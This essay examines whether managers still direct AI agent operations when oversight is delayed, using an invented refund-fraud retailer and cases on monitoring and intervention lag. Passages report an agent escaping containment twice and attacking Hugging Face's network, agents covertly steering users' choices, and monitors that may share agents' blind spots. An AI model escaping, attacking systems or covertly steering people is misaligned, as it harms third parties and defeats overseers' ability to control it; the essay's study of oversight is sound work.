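The managers know about a pending change only 15% of the time because they learn of changes at a review, 14 days before the new policy takes effect.

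These figures come from an invented example, but they point to a weakness in the argument, which assumes that people either direct a whole operation or don't direct it at all. The managers may have lost direction of crockery claims while still directing refunds for shoes and kettles. The conclusion holds for a whole operation only if changes are frequent, unforeseen and broad. A narrow lapse can still be serious even when the other rules work, for example if the failing rule decides which complaints about dangerous products reach the safety team.

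### Directing something and having directed it

A woman's will leaves her house to her niece and $200,000 to the children's ward of a local hospital. After she dies, her executor spends a year carrying it out. She decided where her property should go, and the executor would betray her wishes if he kept the house. But it would be odd to say she is directing him. If the ward closes before he pays the money, she can't choose another use for it. English and American courts can often transfer such a gift to a similar cause, but then the court is revising her instructions.

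On day 50, nothing the retailer's managers think affects any refund, just as nothing the woman thinks does. Unlike her, they will later review the evidence and revise the policy, which they can do every 90 days. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists the inability to set or reset goals among the ways people can lose control. The woman set her goals but can never reset them. The managers might also step in before the 90 days are up, though whether that power is enough is a separate question.

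The prospect of revision affects whether managers are directing refunds on day 50. A novelist is writing a book even on a day she spends at the dentist. Managers can likewise be directing refunds on a day when they do nothing about them, so the requirement that an operation respond to their reasons "now" can't apply to every moment separately. But a novelist who hasn't opened her manuscript for ten years is no longer writing a book. Managers who skip their reviews, or sign the policy each time without looking at the evidence, are moving towards the dead woman's position.

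How long people can leave an AI operation unattended depends on how much conditions change while they are away. If nothing important changes in 90 days, they return to the operation they left, but if several important conditions have changed, they find three months of decisions that they would have wanted to make differently.

Direction therefore seems to come in degrees, as tracking does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to accommodate changes in people's reasons, but they don't say how soon. A time limit would be a natural addition, perhaps three months for the return period and a few days for a fraud that doubles every week. The managers would then direct the operation more fully if it responded sooner and to more of what mattered to them.

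It sounds wrong, though, to say that the managers half directed the payment for the fake vase. Donald Davidson's work on action offers a better account. In his best-known example, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He did one thing, which was intentional when described as turning on the light but not when described as alerting the prowler. Similarly, the managers directed the agent to pay a customer who sent a photograph, but they didn't direct it to pay a fraudster. As the fraud spreads, more of what the agents do falls under descriptions the managers never had in mind.

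People can be responsible for something they were not directing when it happened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a drunk driver who is in no state to control her car when she crashes. She is still responsible, because she chose to drink when she knew that she would be driving. Baum and colleagues go further and hold that whoever sets an agent's agenda must explain and justify what it does, even if she is not to blame, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. On either view, the managers may have to account for the fraudulent refunds of day 50, but that is not evidence that they were directing the refunds.

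### Whether the signatory still understands the operation

Delay also makes the tracing condition harder to meet, mainly because people's understanding of what the system can do becomes outdated. On day 50 the head of refunds, who signed the policy, still knows that complaints will come to her, but her knowledge of the agents dates from day 0. She believes that photographs are good evidence and that the agents misjudge damaged jewellery. If the software supplier updated the model on day 30, she may be wrong about both.

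The condition is more lenient than this suggests, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept somebody who is "in the position to understand". The head of refunds could open the records on day 50 and see what the agents are doing. Whether that puts her in a position to understand depends on the records and on how much time she has. Baum and colleagues rule out a system that produces a million justifications that only machines can read. Nobody could read 4.5 million refund decisions either, but she could read a sample. At three minutes each, 300 random refunds a week would take 15 hours and include about six fraudulent claims if 2% of all refunds were fraudulent. She would still have to recognise the fraud, which is easier when the same cracked vase appears in two claims.

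Rover planners also have to wait until a drive is over to understand the rover's choices. According to NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, they use data from the drive to see why the rover chose one path over the others. What they learn can still improve the next plan. The refund agents don't stop between plans, so when the head of refunds learns on day 90 how they behaved over the past quarter, the fraudsters may already be trying something else.

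Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that people who use a system have a duty to check whether it responds to the reasons that apply in their situation, which may change. Their example is a pilot who relies on an aircraft's automatic systems. If he fails to check them beforehand and later finds that they prevent him from avoiding a collision, the responsibility may trace back to the missed check. They add that designers must not make such checks unreasonably difficult. A flight ends within hours, but the refund operation has no natural end, so a check on day 0 can't satisfy the duty to check indefinitely.

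Delay can also separate understanding from responsiveness. Between day 90 and day 104, the head of refunds knows what is wrong, but the agents keep paying for fakes. After a model update, the agents may give the answers she wants even though she no longer knows how they reach them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it adequately. If the head of refunds renews the policy because last quarter's totals look normal, she will be relying on an understanding that dates from day 0.

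## Whether the power to step in is enough when stepping in takes time

If the head of refunds hears about the faked photographs on day 50, she doesn't have to wait until day 90 to act. She can call an early review, or tell the software supplier to suspend crockery refunds that afternoon. The four-step argument depends on the premise that the managers' reasons reach the agents only through the policy, but the power to step in gives those reasons a second route. Someone could therefore reply that the managers direct every refund they could have stopped or changed, including the millions they leave alone.

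### The driver who leaves the car alone

Harry Frankfurt gives the classic example in *The Problem of Action* (1978). A car is coasting downhill, and the driver likes its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Frankfurt holds that he is still guiding the car, because he is ready to intervene and could do so "more or less effectively".

Frankfurt was arguing against the view, associated with Davidson, that a movement counts as an action because of the reasons that caused it. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) defends Frankfurt with two well-known problem cases. In one, a climber wants to be rid of the companion hanging from her rope, and the thought unnerves her so much that she loses her grip. In the other, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. In both cases, the person's wish for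 the death helped to cause it, but it seems wrong to say that either of them killed intentionally. Di Nucci argues that this is because neither was in control of what happened.

A policy can misfire in the same way. Suppose the managers announce stricter rules to reduce refund spending, and so many customers rush to read them that the website crashes and nobody can file a claim. The managers wanted spending to fall and caused it to fall, but they didn't direct the fall. So whether they direct the refunds on day 50 depends on what they could do about those refunds, as well as on whether the refunds come from a policy they wrote.

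Philip Pettit calls a related idea virtual control. In *The Virtual Reality of Homo Economicus* (1995), he considers the objection that people mostly act from habit and custom, without calculating their own benefit. Pettit replies that self-interest can control their behaviour anyway. People follow a habit without thinking as long as it does little harm to their interests, but if it starts to do serious harm, they notice and begin to calculate. A cowboy has this kind of control over his cattle if he lets them wander and rides after any that stray too far.

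The managers need either to watch the operation, as Frankfurt's driver watches the road, or to have something alert them, like the alarm that Pettit's creature of habit relies on. They have the power to step in, but they check only once every 90 days. On day 50 they are content with crockery refunds only because they don't know about the fakes, and nothing has alerted them.

### When the brakes are late

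Suppose the hill is 12 kilometres long and the car rolls at a steady 10 metres a second, so the descent takes 20 minutes. A child might run into the road on the way down. A ford at the bottom may be flooded, and the driver has the radio on for warnings.

If the brakes take one second to respond, the car rolls another 10 metres before it begins to slow. The driver can still stop for the ford, and for the child unless she steps out just in front of him. The car is still enough like an ordinary one that Frankfurt's verdict applies.

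If the brakes take ten minutes to respond, the car rolls another six kilometres first. The driver can still keep it out of the ford if he hears the flood warning in the first half of the descent, but he can do nothing for the child. Although he is as attentive as before, he now guides the car only with respect to the ford.

If the brakes respond only after the car has reached the bottom of the hill, pressing the pedal at any point on the way down does not change the descent. The driver is still ready to intervene, which meets half of Frankfurt's requirement, but he can no longer do so effectively.

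Frankfurt credits the driver with guidance because the car's movement would change if it started to go wrong. When an intervention can take effect only after an outcome is final, the outcome is the same whether or not the person intervenes, so her readiness makes no difference to it. The power to step in therefore counts towards directing an outcome only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect < time until the outcome is final

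All these times are measured from the moment things start to go wrong. An outcome is final once nobody can prevent or undo it with reasonable effort or expense. The left-hand side is the stopping lag if the intervention is a halt, and the revision lag if it is a new policy.

At the retailer, a payment to a fraudster is final within minutes, so no manager can act quickly enough to stop one, but the total loss builds up over weeks. Suppose the fraud starts on day 20, somebody notices the extra crockery claims a week later, and the managers suspend crockery refunds the next day, after the agents have paid fraudsters $320,000. Without the suspension, the agents would have paid another $3.04 million by day 104, when the new policy takes effect. The suspension therefore prevents about 90% of the possible loss, but none of the payments in the first eight days. The power to step in is enough to direct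 the operation over several weeks, but not to control each decision in it.

Managers have longer to correct other mistakes. They can pay a wrongly refused claim a month later, with an apology. If the agents misfile a complaint about a kettle that gives electric shocks, the managers have until the next customer plugs one in to correct the mistake.

### What happens during the wait

A delay doesn't always weaken control. In one of Pettit's examples, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and makes the friend promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks for it. When the friend refuses to hand over the key one evening, the friend is still acting under the man's control. The delay does no harm because the man stays sober while he waits, which is what he wanted when he set up the arrangement.

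In a hypothetical case that Lena Trabucco describes for the Modern War Institute, a drone detects a vehicle carrying enemy forces, predicts that it will enter a residential area in 15 seconds, and asks its operator to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still thinking. With one second left, the drone has received no answer, so it fires without authorisation and kills six noncombatants.

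The operator had the power to refuse, but only about 14 seconds to judge who was in the vehicle and who was nearby. Anyone who counts that power alone as control would have to say that he controlled the strike, which is hard to accept when he had so little time. Trabucco asks whether supervision can amount to control if the human cannot keep pace with the machine. Like Umbrello, she also considers the designers and planners who had made important choices long before.

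Somebody had also decided that the drone would fire if the operator didn't answer in time. If it had held its fire, the army would have lost a target because the operator was slow, but six people would not have died. The refund agents also act by default, since they go on paying until someone tells them to stop.

### Stopping is not steering

Frankfurt's driver can adjust both the speed and the direction of his car. If he had brakes but no steering wheel, he could keep it from hitting anything if he stopped in time, but he couldn't choose which town it went to. Similarly, a person who can only halt an operation can veto what it does but can't make it do something else.

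Imagine a consumer regulator that watches the retailer closely and can suspend all its refunds within an hour if the agents start refusing lawful claims. The regulator is prepared and able to intervene, so it passes Frankfurt's test, perhaps more easily than the managers do. But it doesn't direct the refunds. It sets a limit within which the retailer can be as generous or as mean as it likes. Di Nucci acknowledges that an account of action built on guidance would have to show that guidance is sufficient as well as necessary. For organisations, it does not seem to be sufficient. The managers have a better claim to be directing the refunds than the regulator does, because the agents are carrying out the managers' policy and the managers can rewrite it.

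A veto can provide some steering if somebody keeps offering alternatives. A manager who rejects an agent's draft letters until she sees one she likes has some choice over the letter, though only among the drafts the agent produces. Halting crockery refunds produces no alternatives, and unpaid claims pile up. The agents can infer from the halt that something is wrong, but not whether the managers would rather accept some fraud or make every customer return the pieces. They can learn that only from a revised policy, which takes another 14 days.

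Halting also has costs, which affect how readily people do it. Before the fraud, about 2,500 customers a day made crockery claims. Suspending crockery refunds saves the retailer $40,000 a day, so it is worthwhile as long as keeping an honest customer waiting costs less than $16. If the managers could only stop all refunds at once, they would keep 49,000 honest customers a day waiting to prevent the same fraud, and halting would be worthwhile only if each delay cost the retailer less than about 82 cents. The managers would be right to hesitate before doing that, and their hesitation would lengthen the stopping lag.

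Some activities cannot be stopped safely. A driver who brakes on a level crossing may be worse off than one who keeps going.

### How long people have taken to stop

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital began using new code in its order router, a program that splits customers' orders to buy or sell shares and sends the pieces to the market. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, a technician had failed to copy the code to one of eight servers. On that server, a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 started running again and kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. It made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

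Noticing the problem took very little of that time. An internal system began sending emails about the error at 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. It sent 97, but staff didn't usually read messages of that kind. When the market opened, senior staff saw large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders, although Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of its other trading.

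Knight's staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was correctly installed, so the old program started running on those too. They could have stopped the router before trying to fix it. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when technical staff should disconnect a faulty system.

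At the time, Knight's staff couldn't quickly tell where the new trades came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. The monitoring tool also fell behind when volumes were high, and its reports became inaccurate when staff most needed them. The router normally handled about 1% of all trading in listed US shares, so switching it off by mistake would have hurt many customers. Stopping also didn't undo the trades. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

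The timing was similar in an AI case from September 2026. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour in a training run within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Pistillo and colleagues, who quote these times from OpenAI's own report, also infer from public documents that staff are expected to dismiss a flag or pause the activity within 30 minutes. If we count the 2.5 hours from the start of the review, the stopping lag was up to 2 hours 48 minutes, and about nine tenths of it came after the review began. The reviewers may have spent that time confirming what had happened or finding someone with the authority to end an expensive run, but we can't tell which from the times alone.

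In July 2026 OpenAI had been much slower to notice. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported an attack by AI agents without knowing which model was behind it. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* recounts that OpenAI admitted its agent's involvement the following week. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, about a week after the attack had ended.

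OpenAI could have shut the agents down at any time during the attack on Hugging Face, but its staff didn't know there was a reason to. They had also had an earlier chance to stop the agents. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), staff had spotted a previous escape and cleaned up the affected system. That intervention was prompt enough, but it left the agents running. Two days later the agents escaped again, this time undetected, and OpenAI shut them down only after they had broken into Hugging Face's network.

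After the July incident, OpenAI said it was using significantly more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning so that it could intervene more quickly. The 15-minute flag in September fits that, though the two incidents are too different to show a trend. Better monitoring would do little to shorten the 2.5 hours that followed the flag.

All three cases became public because something went wrong. Staff who stop a faulty system in 30 seconds rarely make the news, so these cases show what can delay a stop but not how long stopping usually takes.

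### Readiness after years of coasting

Frankfurt's driver presumably drove to the top of the hill, so he is in practice, but a supervisor who has watched agents work without trouble for two years may not be. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. It builds on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out an irony of automation: the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to take over when it matters most.

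Mitchell and colleagues collect several signs that people who work with AI agents lose touch with the work. Users who have to approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced developers come to treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The paper sets out a position rather than a new experiment, and some of its evidence comes from users' own reports or from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so it is hard to say how large the effect is for someone whose job is to supervise agents. The effect is still plausible, and it would slow decisions, because someone who has lost touch with the work needs longer to understand an alarm or has to ask the agents what it means.

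The second option also carries a risk. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. The figure would be more informative if compared with how often people choose the same option unaided. But if agents have that much influence, a manager who steps in on an agent's advice may be doing little more than approving the agent's choice.

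Mitchell and colleagues recommend building pauses into agents' work, rotating supervisors, and training them to recognise their own fatigue. At the retailer, the head of refunds could settle a few dozen crockery claims herself each month. This would take a couple of hours and keep her familiar with what a real broken vase looks like.

### Measuring the time to a human response

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies measure and disclose their *time-to-review-and-patch*. It has three parts: the time from an agent's action to a monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to adequate mitigation. For the September run, these were up to 15 minutes, three minutes and 2.5 hours. Reporting the parts separately would show a company whether it needs a better monitor, more reviewers or clearer authority to act.

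The third part is ambiguous because a company can mitigate a problem by halting the agents or by correcting what made them go wrong. A company that halts them quickly but takes three months to fix the cause has a short stopping lag and a long revision lag. Reporting both would be better, since a single number would leave one out.

The available figures on human review cover internal use of agents at two companies. A transcript here is the record of one agent's session.

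| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag | About 100,000 a week | Anthropic |
| Share of transcripts they flag | 1 or 2 in 1,000 | Anthropic |
| Transcripts that people at Anthropic review | About 50 a week | Anthropic |
| All transcripts on the platform | 50–100 million a week | Inference by Pistillo and colleagues |
| Share of all transcripts that people review | 0.00005–0.0001% | Inference by Pistillo and colleagues |
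| Share of OpenAI's coding-agent sessions escalated for review | 0.001–0.01% | Inference by Pistillo and colleagues from OpenAI's reporting |

Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and nobody outside the company has published a check of them. If they are right, people read about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, after automated filters have selected them and AI systems have summarised them.

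Anthropic also reports that these reviews almost always happen within a week of the session, and within a few days early in a model's deployment. That is far too slow to stop an agent that finishes its work in an hour, but the reviews can still help people improve the monitors or change the agents' instructions, so they are a form of revision. Only automatic blocks, or staff who respond to urgent alerts, as in September, can stop an agent within the hour.

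Pistillo and colleagues worry about a surge in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept to 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. They accept that a company could work faster in an emergency. If all 5,000 came from one training run, the company might not need to read most of them, because stopping the run would deal with them all. The backlog is a more serious problem if the flags come from hundreds of unrelated jobs and someone has to decide which jobs to stop.

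### When fifty reviews are enough

Human review can still be useful at these percentages. If 2% of refunds are fraudulent and the head of refunds reads 50 random ones each day, she has a 64% chance of seeing at least one fraud on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. Those 50 are only 0.1% of the day's refunds. At the shop with 500 refunds a day, they would be 10%, but her chances would be almost the same because they depend almost entirely on how many refunds she reads.

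Reading transcripts at random works well for detecting a stale policy, which tends to produce the same mistake many times, but it will almost certainly miss rare events. If 100 out of 100 million transcripts in a week contain something seriously harmful, someone who reads 50 at random has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding any of them.

Targeting the review can greatly raise the chance of finding a harmful transcript. Suppose a monitor flags 100,000 of the transcripts, including 90 of the harmful ones. A reviewer who reads 50 of the flagged transcripts at random has a 4% chance of finding at least one. If a second filter narrows the 100,000 to 1,000 and keeps 80 of the harmful ones, reading 50 at random gives her a chance of about 99%. If the 80 have a common cause, finding one may be enough to lead her to the rest.

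These numbers are invented, and whether 50 reviews a week are enough depends on how good the filters are. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch, in which case the filters would remove the transcripts that people most need to see. They also say that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated its summaries or the human review that follows, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Fifty reviews might therefore be plenty or far too few. Picking some of the 50 at random from the transcripts that the monitors did not flag would be a sensible precaution, but it would catch only fairly common failures.

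Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing the whole chain by planting known flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airport security already does this by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the assessors already know. Apollo Research has run tests of this kind on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published one for the human reviewers behind them. The results would probably be somewhat better than normal performance, because people pay more attention when they suspect a test.

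The same tests could also measure how long it takes to step in. The retailer could plant a batch of faked crockery photographs on an ordinary day, with the payments blocked, and record how long somebody took to notice and suspend the refunds. If it took three weeks, the managers would know that their power to step in does not yet protect against losses that become final sooner.

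## Stating purposes instead of rules, and who then makes the policy

Besides stepping in, the managers can influence refunds between reviews by telling the agents what the refund policy is for. The argument that direction lapses rests on the assumption that the managers' reasons reach the agents only through a fixed text. That is true of an agent that checks for a photograph because the text requires one. But an agent that knows why the managers want a photograph might notice that photographs no longer prove anything and look for another way to achieve the same end.

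### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines the difference by timing, with lawmakers deciding what a rule requires before people act and courts deciding what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to apply.

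Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, compares two ways to regulate water pollution. If lawmakers list the banned chemicals, they have to study each one first, but then any factory can read the list. If they ban the release of "hazardous substances", they need hardly any preparation, but factories and courts have to work out what the ban covers. Rules suit common activities such as dry cleaning, because lawmakers do the work once for thousands of small firms. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, that work may never be worth the effort.

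By this reasoning, a retailer with 50,000 requests a day should write rules. But agents may greatly reduce the cost of applying a standard. Suppose a crockery rule costs $20,000 more to write than a standard, and applying the standard takes a clerk two extra minutes per claim, at a cost of $1. With 2,500 crockery claims a day, the rule pays for itself in eight days. If an agent can do the extra thinking for one cent per claim, the rule takes 800 days to pay for itself, and fraudsters will probably have found a way around it by then. The figures are invented and leave out the cost of mistakes, but they show why cheaper judgement favours standards where rules soon go out of date.

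The 60-day return period should probably stay a rule, since customers plan around it. But precise rules also help people who want to evade them, as Kaplow notes about taxes. A fraudster can't avoid a request for proof just by keeping claims under $50 if the agents ask for proof whenever a claim looks doubtful.

Kaplow also warns against assuming that rules change slowly. Lawmakers often revise detailed tax codes, for example. A standard's meaning can change without anyone rewriting the standard, but people then find that meaning harder to predict.

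### Commander's intent

Armies face this problem because an order can become outdated within hours. In the nineteenth century, Prussian officers developed a style of command in which they told subordinates what to achieve and left much of the method to them. Under modern American doctrine, commanders give a "commander's intent", a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation they want at the end. Subordinates can then act without new orders when the plan fails.

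Suppose a colonel orders a captain to take a hill so that the enemy can't fire from it on a bridge the division will cross at dawn. At midnight the enemy moves to a ridge on the other side of the bridge. A captain who was told only to take the hill will take it even though it's empty, but if he knows the purpose of the order, he can attack the ridge, or at least ask whether he should.

The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) calls for competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the situation as well as a statement of intent. Officers build these partly by training together. The captain may know roughly how many soldiers the colonel would risk for the ridge because he has seen her make similar decisions in exercises. She will still give him fixed limits, such as where he may not fire. He uses her intent to guide his choices where the rest of the order leaves him free to decide.

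### The refund policy as a purpose

A purpose usually goes out of date more slowly than a rule because it depends on fewer facts. The purpose of the managers' photograph rule is to pay honest claims without paying many false ones. The rule also assumes that photographs are hard to fake, that nearly all customers can take one, and that smaller claims aren't worth checking. Suppose each assumption fails once a year on average and the purpose changes once every five years. Under the staleness model, with the retailer's present timetable, the rule fits about 61% of the time and the purpose about 97%.

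The agents may pursue the aim badly even while the managers still endorse it. The aim is more distal than the rule on the proximity scale, so the agents have more to work out before they can act on it.

The managers might replace the photograph rule with this:

> Quickly refund customers whose crockery arrived broken, without asking for more proof than an honest person can easily give. Keep false claims low enough that honest customers don't pay for them.

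On day 20, fraudsters learn to fake photographs. On day 23, an agent notices the same crack in two vases from different customers, searches recent claims and estimates that 1,000 of the 3,500 crockery claims a day are false. The agents would keep paying them under the old rule, but under the new instruction they consider what else they could do.

Suppose that returning the broken pieces costs the retailer $8 in postage, that fraudsters have no pieces to send, and that they all use new accounts. Suppose also that four in five honest customers have bought from the retailer for at least a year. Leaving out the refunds it owes to honest customers, the retailer would then face these costs:

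| Response to the fakes | Cost per day | Honest customers made to wait a week |
|---|---|---|
| Keep paying | $40,000 | None |
| Ask everyone to return the pieces | $20,000 | 2,500 a day |
| Ask only new customers to return the pieces | $4,000 | 500 a day |

If the agents ask only new customers for the pieces, they save the retailer about $2.9 million between day 23 and day 104, when the next scheduled policy would take effect. This is a strong reply to the claim that the managers' reasons reach the agents only through the policy's text. The managers didn't foresee the fakes, but their aim still helped determine what the agents did about them.

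The instruction rules out some responses, such as refusing all crockery claims. But it doesn't determine which of the three in the table is best, because it gives no way to compare an honest customer's wait with money lost to a thief. The managers could add a dollar value for a week's wait. Asking everyone for the pieces would be worse than paying the fraudsters if that value were $10, but better if it were $5. Asking only new customers would give the smallest total loss in both cases, but managers who think it unfair to treat newcomers differently would have to put a dollar value on the unfairness too.

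These weights depend on profit margins, rivals' service and what customers will tolerate, so they can go out of date much sooner than the aim. If the managers make a purpose exact enough to settle every case, it will have many of the weaknesses of a rule.

### Who supplies the missing content

The objection to directing agents by purpose is that the vaguer the instruction, the less of the resulting policy comes from the people who gave it. If managers don't say how to weigh competing purposes, the agents have to decide. This follows from Kaplow's definition of a standard, in which whoever applies the standard gives it part of its content. An agent that must ask for a photograph for refund claims above $50 has little to decide, while one told only to treat customers fairly has to decide most of the refund policy.

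A defender could reply that interpreting an instruction differs from inventing one. An assistant who knows her employer well can book a hotel he would like without being given a description, and her choice still reflects his tastes. Similarly, the agents could study how the managers settled earlier disputes and predict what the managers would want done about the fakes.

The tracking condition suggests a way to check whether this is happening. Two retailers might give the same instruction to the same AI model, though one retailer's managers have always tolerated some fraud to keep customers happy and the other's call the police over a stolen chocolate bar. If the agents respond to the fakes the same way at both retailers, the managers' differences had no effect, and the choice probably came from the model. If each retailer's agents do what its managers would have chosen, the managers' reasons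 shaped the response. A company could try this in a simulation before relying on a broad instruction.

The agents could also ask the managers, but companies have an incentive to avoid that. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that around 80% of Claude sessions amount to idle waiting for human input. Broader instructions reduce the waiting because agents ask fewer questions. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that once agents set research priorities, people may lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing and how. At the retailer, the managers might see fraud falling and never learn that the agents had decided to make new customers wait.

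### How an interim solution becomes the policy

The political scientist Jacob Hacker used the term drift for cases where a rule's effects change because circumstances change while its text does not. His 2004 paper, *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, examined American social programmes that had survived most attempts to cut them but protected people less as jobs and families became less secure. The US federal minimum wage is another example of drift. It stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to 2025, while rising prices cut what it could buy by about a third. Hacker stressed that drift isn't always an oversight, since people who benefit from it may block an update.

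Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), distinguish drift from conversion, in which people use an existing institution or rule for new purposes. The US Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 to restrain business monopolies, but courts also used it against trade unions. In 1908 the Supreme Court applied it to a boycott by a hatters' union.

The photograph rule drifts when fake photographs become common, because the same text now lets fraudsters collect refunds. It would undergo conversion if the agents, under pressure to keep refunds at 10% of sales, asked for one photograph after another until customers gave up, because the rule would then discourage honest claims. Stating purposes instead of rules reduces drift because agents can adapt to new circumstances. But it may make conversion easier, since an agent can present almost any new practice as an interpretation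 of a broad aim.

Agents can also quickly turn a solution for one case into a rule for many. Kaplow describes legal precedent as turning a standard, at least partly, into a rule, because a court's decision guides later ones. Agents with a shared memory could do in minutes what may take courts years. For example, they could record on day 23 that new customers must return broken crockery, and follow that note from the next claim onwards.

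By the time the managers meet on day 90, the agents have settled about 167,500 honest crockery claims this way. The warehouse has set aside a bench for inspecting the pieces, the website explains the procedure, and regular customers expect their money at once. The managers' figures show that fraud is low, but they have no comparable figures for the other responses because the agents never tried them. Changing the procedure would cost money and annoy people, so the managers will probably make it formal policy, although the agents made most of that choice on day 23.

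That result may be acceptable, since the managers might have chosen the same procedure themselves. Kaplow points out that courts sometimes leave a question open for decades and then settle it with little more information than they had at the start. They would often have learned more from a study than from waiting for a suitable case. The managers could likewise learn more by comparing two procedures for a week than by using one for 67 days.

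### Whose intention the organisation acts on

Between day 23 and day 90, the retailer follows a procedure that no manager has considered. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) helps to explain how that can count as the retailer's own doing. They hold that a group is an agent if it forms beliefs and aims and acts on them in a reasonably rational way. Companies can meet this test, but not simply by taking a majority vote on every question. Suppose three managers vote on what to do about the fakes:

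| | Fakes are common | If fakes are common, customers should return the pieces | Customers should return the pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent, even though each manager's are consistent. To act rationally, the retailer has to give up one of the majority's conclusions. If it keeps the first two, it will make customers return the pieces although most managers oppose that. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitude on a question can't always be a simple function of its members' attitudes on the same question. On their view, a group can be an agent in its own right, even though it consists only of its members and the way they are organised.

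In an ordinary company, the managers would notice the contradiction and talk again. If they send the results straight to the agents, the agents have to resolve the contradiction, and the retailer ends up with a consistent policy that its managers didn't decide on.

There is some reason to attribute the day-23 procedure to the managers. They intended the agents to deal with new kinds of fraud, much as someone who asks a friend to pick a restaurant intends to eat wherever the friend books, even if she has never heard of the place. But if the friend books an Ethiopian restaurant, she would hardly say she had intended to eat Ethiopian food, and the managers didn't intend to make new customers wait.

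There is also a case that the agents make the policy. Their note about new customers settles a question and guides later conduct, as Bratman says intentions do, whether or not the agents have any experiences. It is less clear who holds the intention, since thousands of copies of a model may read the note, and all of them may have stopped running before the next claim arrives.

A third answer is that the intention belongs to the retailer as a whole, including its managers, agents and records. Umbrello treats the army behind the night air strike in a similar way, drawing on Ekelhof's account of the military as a "supraindividual agent". This answer helps a customer with a complaint, because she can hold the retailer responsible without finding out who wrote the note. But it doesn't show that people direct the retailer, since an organisation could act consistently on a plan that none of its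 people had formed.

If the agents had no shared memory, there might be no settled intention. Some copies might ask for the pieces, others for a video, and others might just pay. The retailer would then have no policy on crockery claims, even though one could average how the copies treated them.

The most plausible view is that ownership of the procedure changes over time. On day 23, the agents choose how to pursue the managers' goal. The procedure becomes the retailer's as the warehouse and the website come to depend on it. It becomes the managers' own only when they understand it and keep it even though they could reject it. Until then, the managers direct what the agents are trying to achieve with crockery refunds, but not how the agents treat new customers.

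### The East India Company

Companies had distant subordinates long before AI, and the English East India Company, founded in 1600, is a demanding test of whether agents add anything new. Its directors in London ran a large trade with India by letter. A ship usually took about six months each way and had to sail in the right season, so a reply took at least a year and often closer to two.

The directors could therefore make few individual decisions about business in India. They sent long letters of instruction and lists of the cloth they wanted, and left councils in Bombay, Madras and Calcutta to make the purchases and deal with Indian rulers. The councils had to keep minutes and send copies home.

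The directors kept considerable control over the trade. They decided how much silver to send, hired the ships, sold the returning goods at auction in London, and appointed and dismissed staff. The economic historian Santhi Hejeebu argues in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (2005) that dismissal was an effective threat even at that distance. The Company paid its employees little but let them trade within Asia on their own account, a valuable privilege they would lose if dismissed.

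The directors had much less control over war and territory. They generally preferred trade to conquest, which was expensive. But in August 1765 Robert Clive, who was governing Bengal for the Company, accepted the right to collect taxes there and in neighbouring provinces, which together had more people than Britain. The news reached London in April 1766, and the directors kept the new revenue. In 1784 Parliament declared that schemes of conquest in India were against the nation's wishes. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, conquered large areas anyway. He was replaced in 1805, but the Company kept most of the land.

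Instructions from London sometimes failed even after the ships had delivered them. In January 1765 new agreements reached Calcutta that banned employees from taking large presents from Indian rulers. Members of the council put off signing them and within weeks took large presents from the new ruler of Bengal. They knew what London wanted, but they had a great deal to gain by ignoring it.

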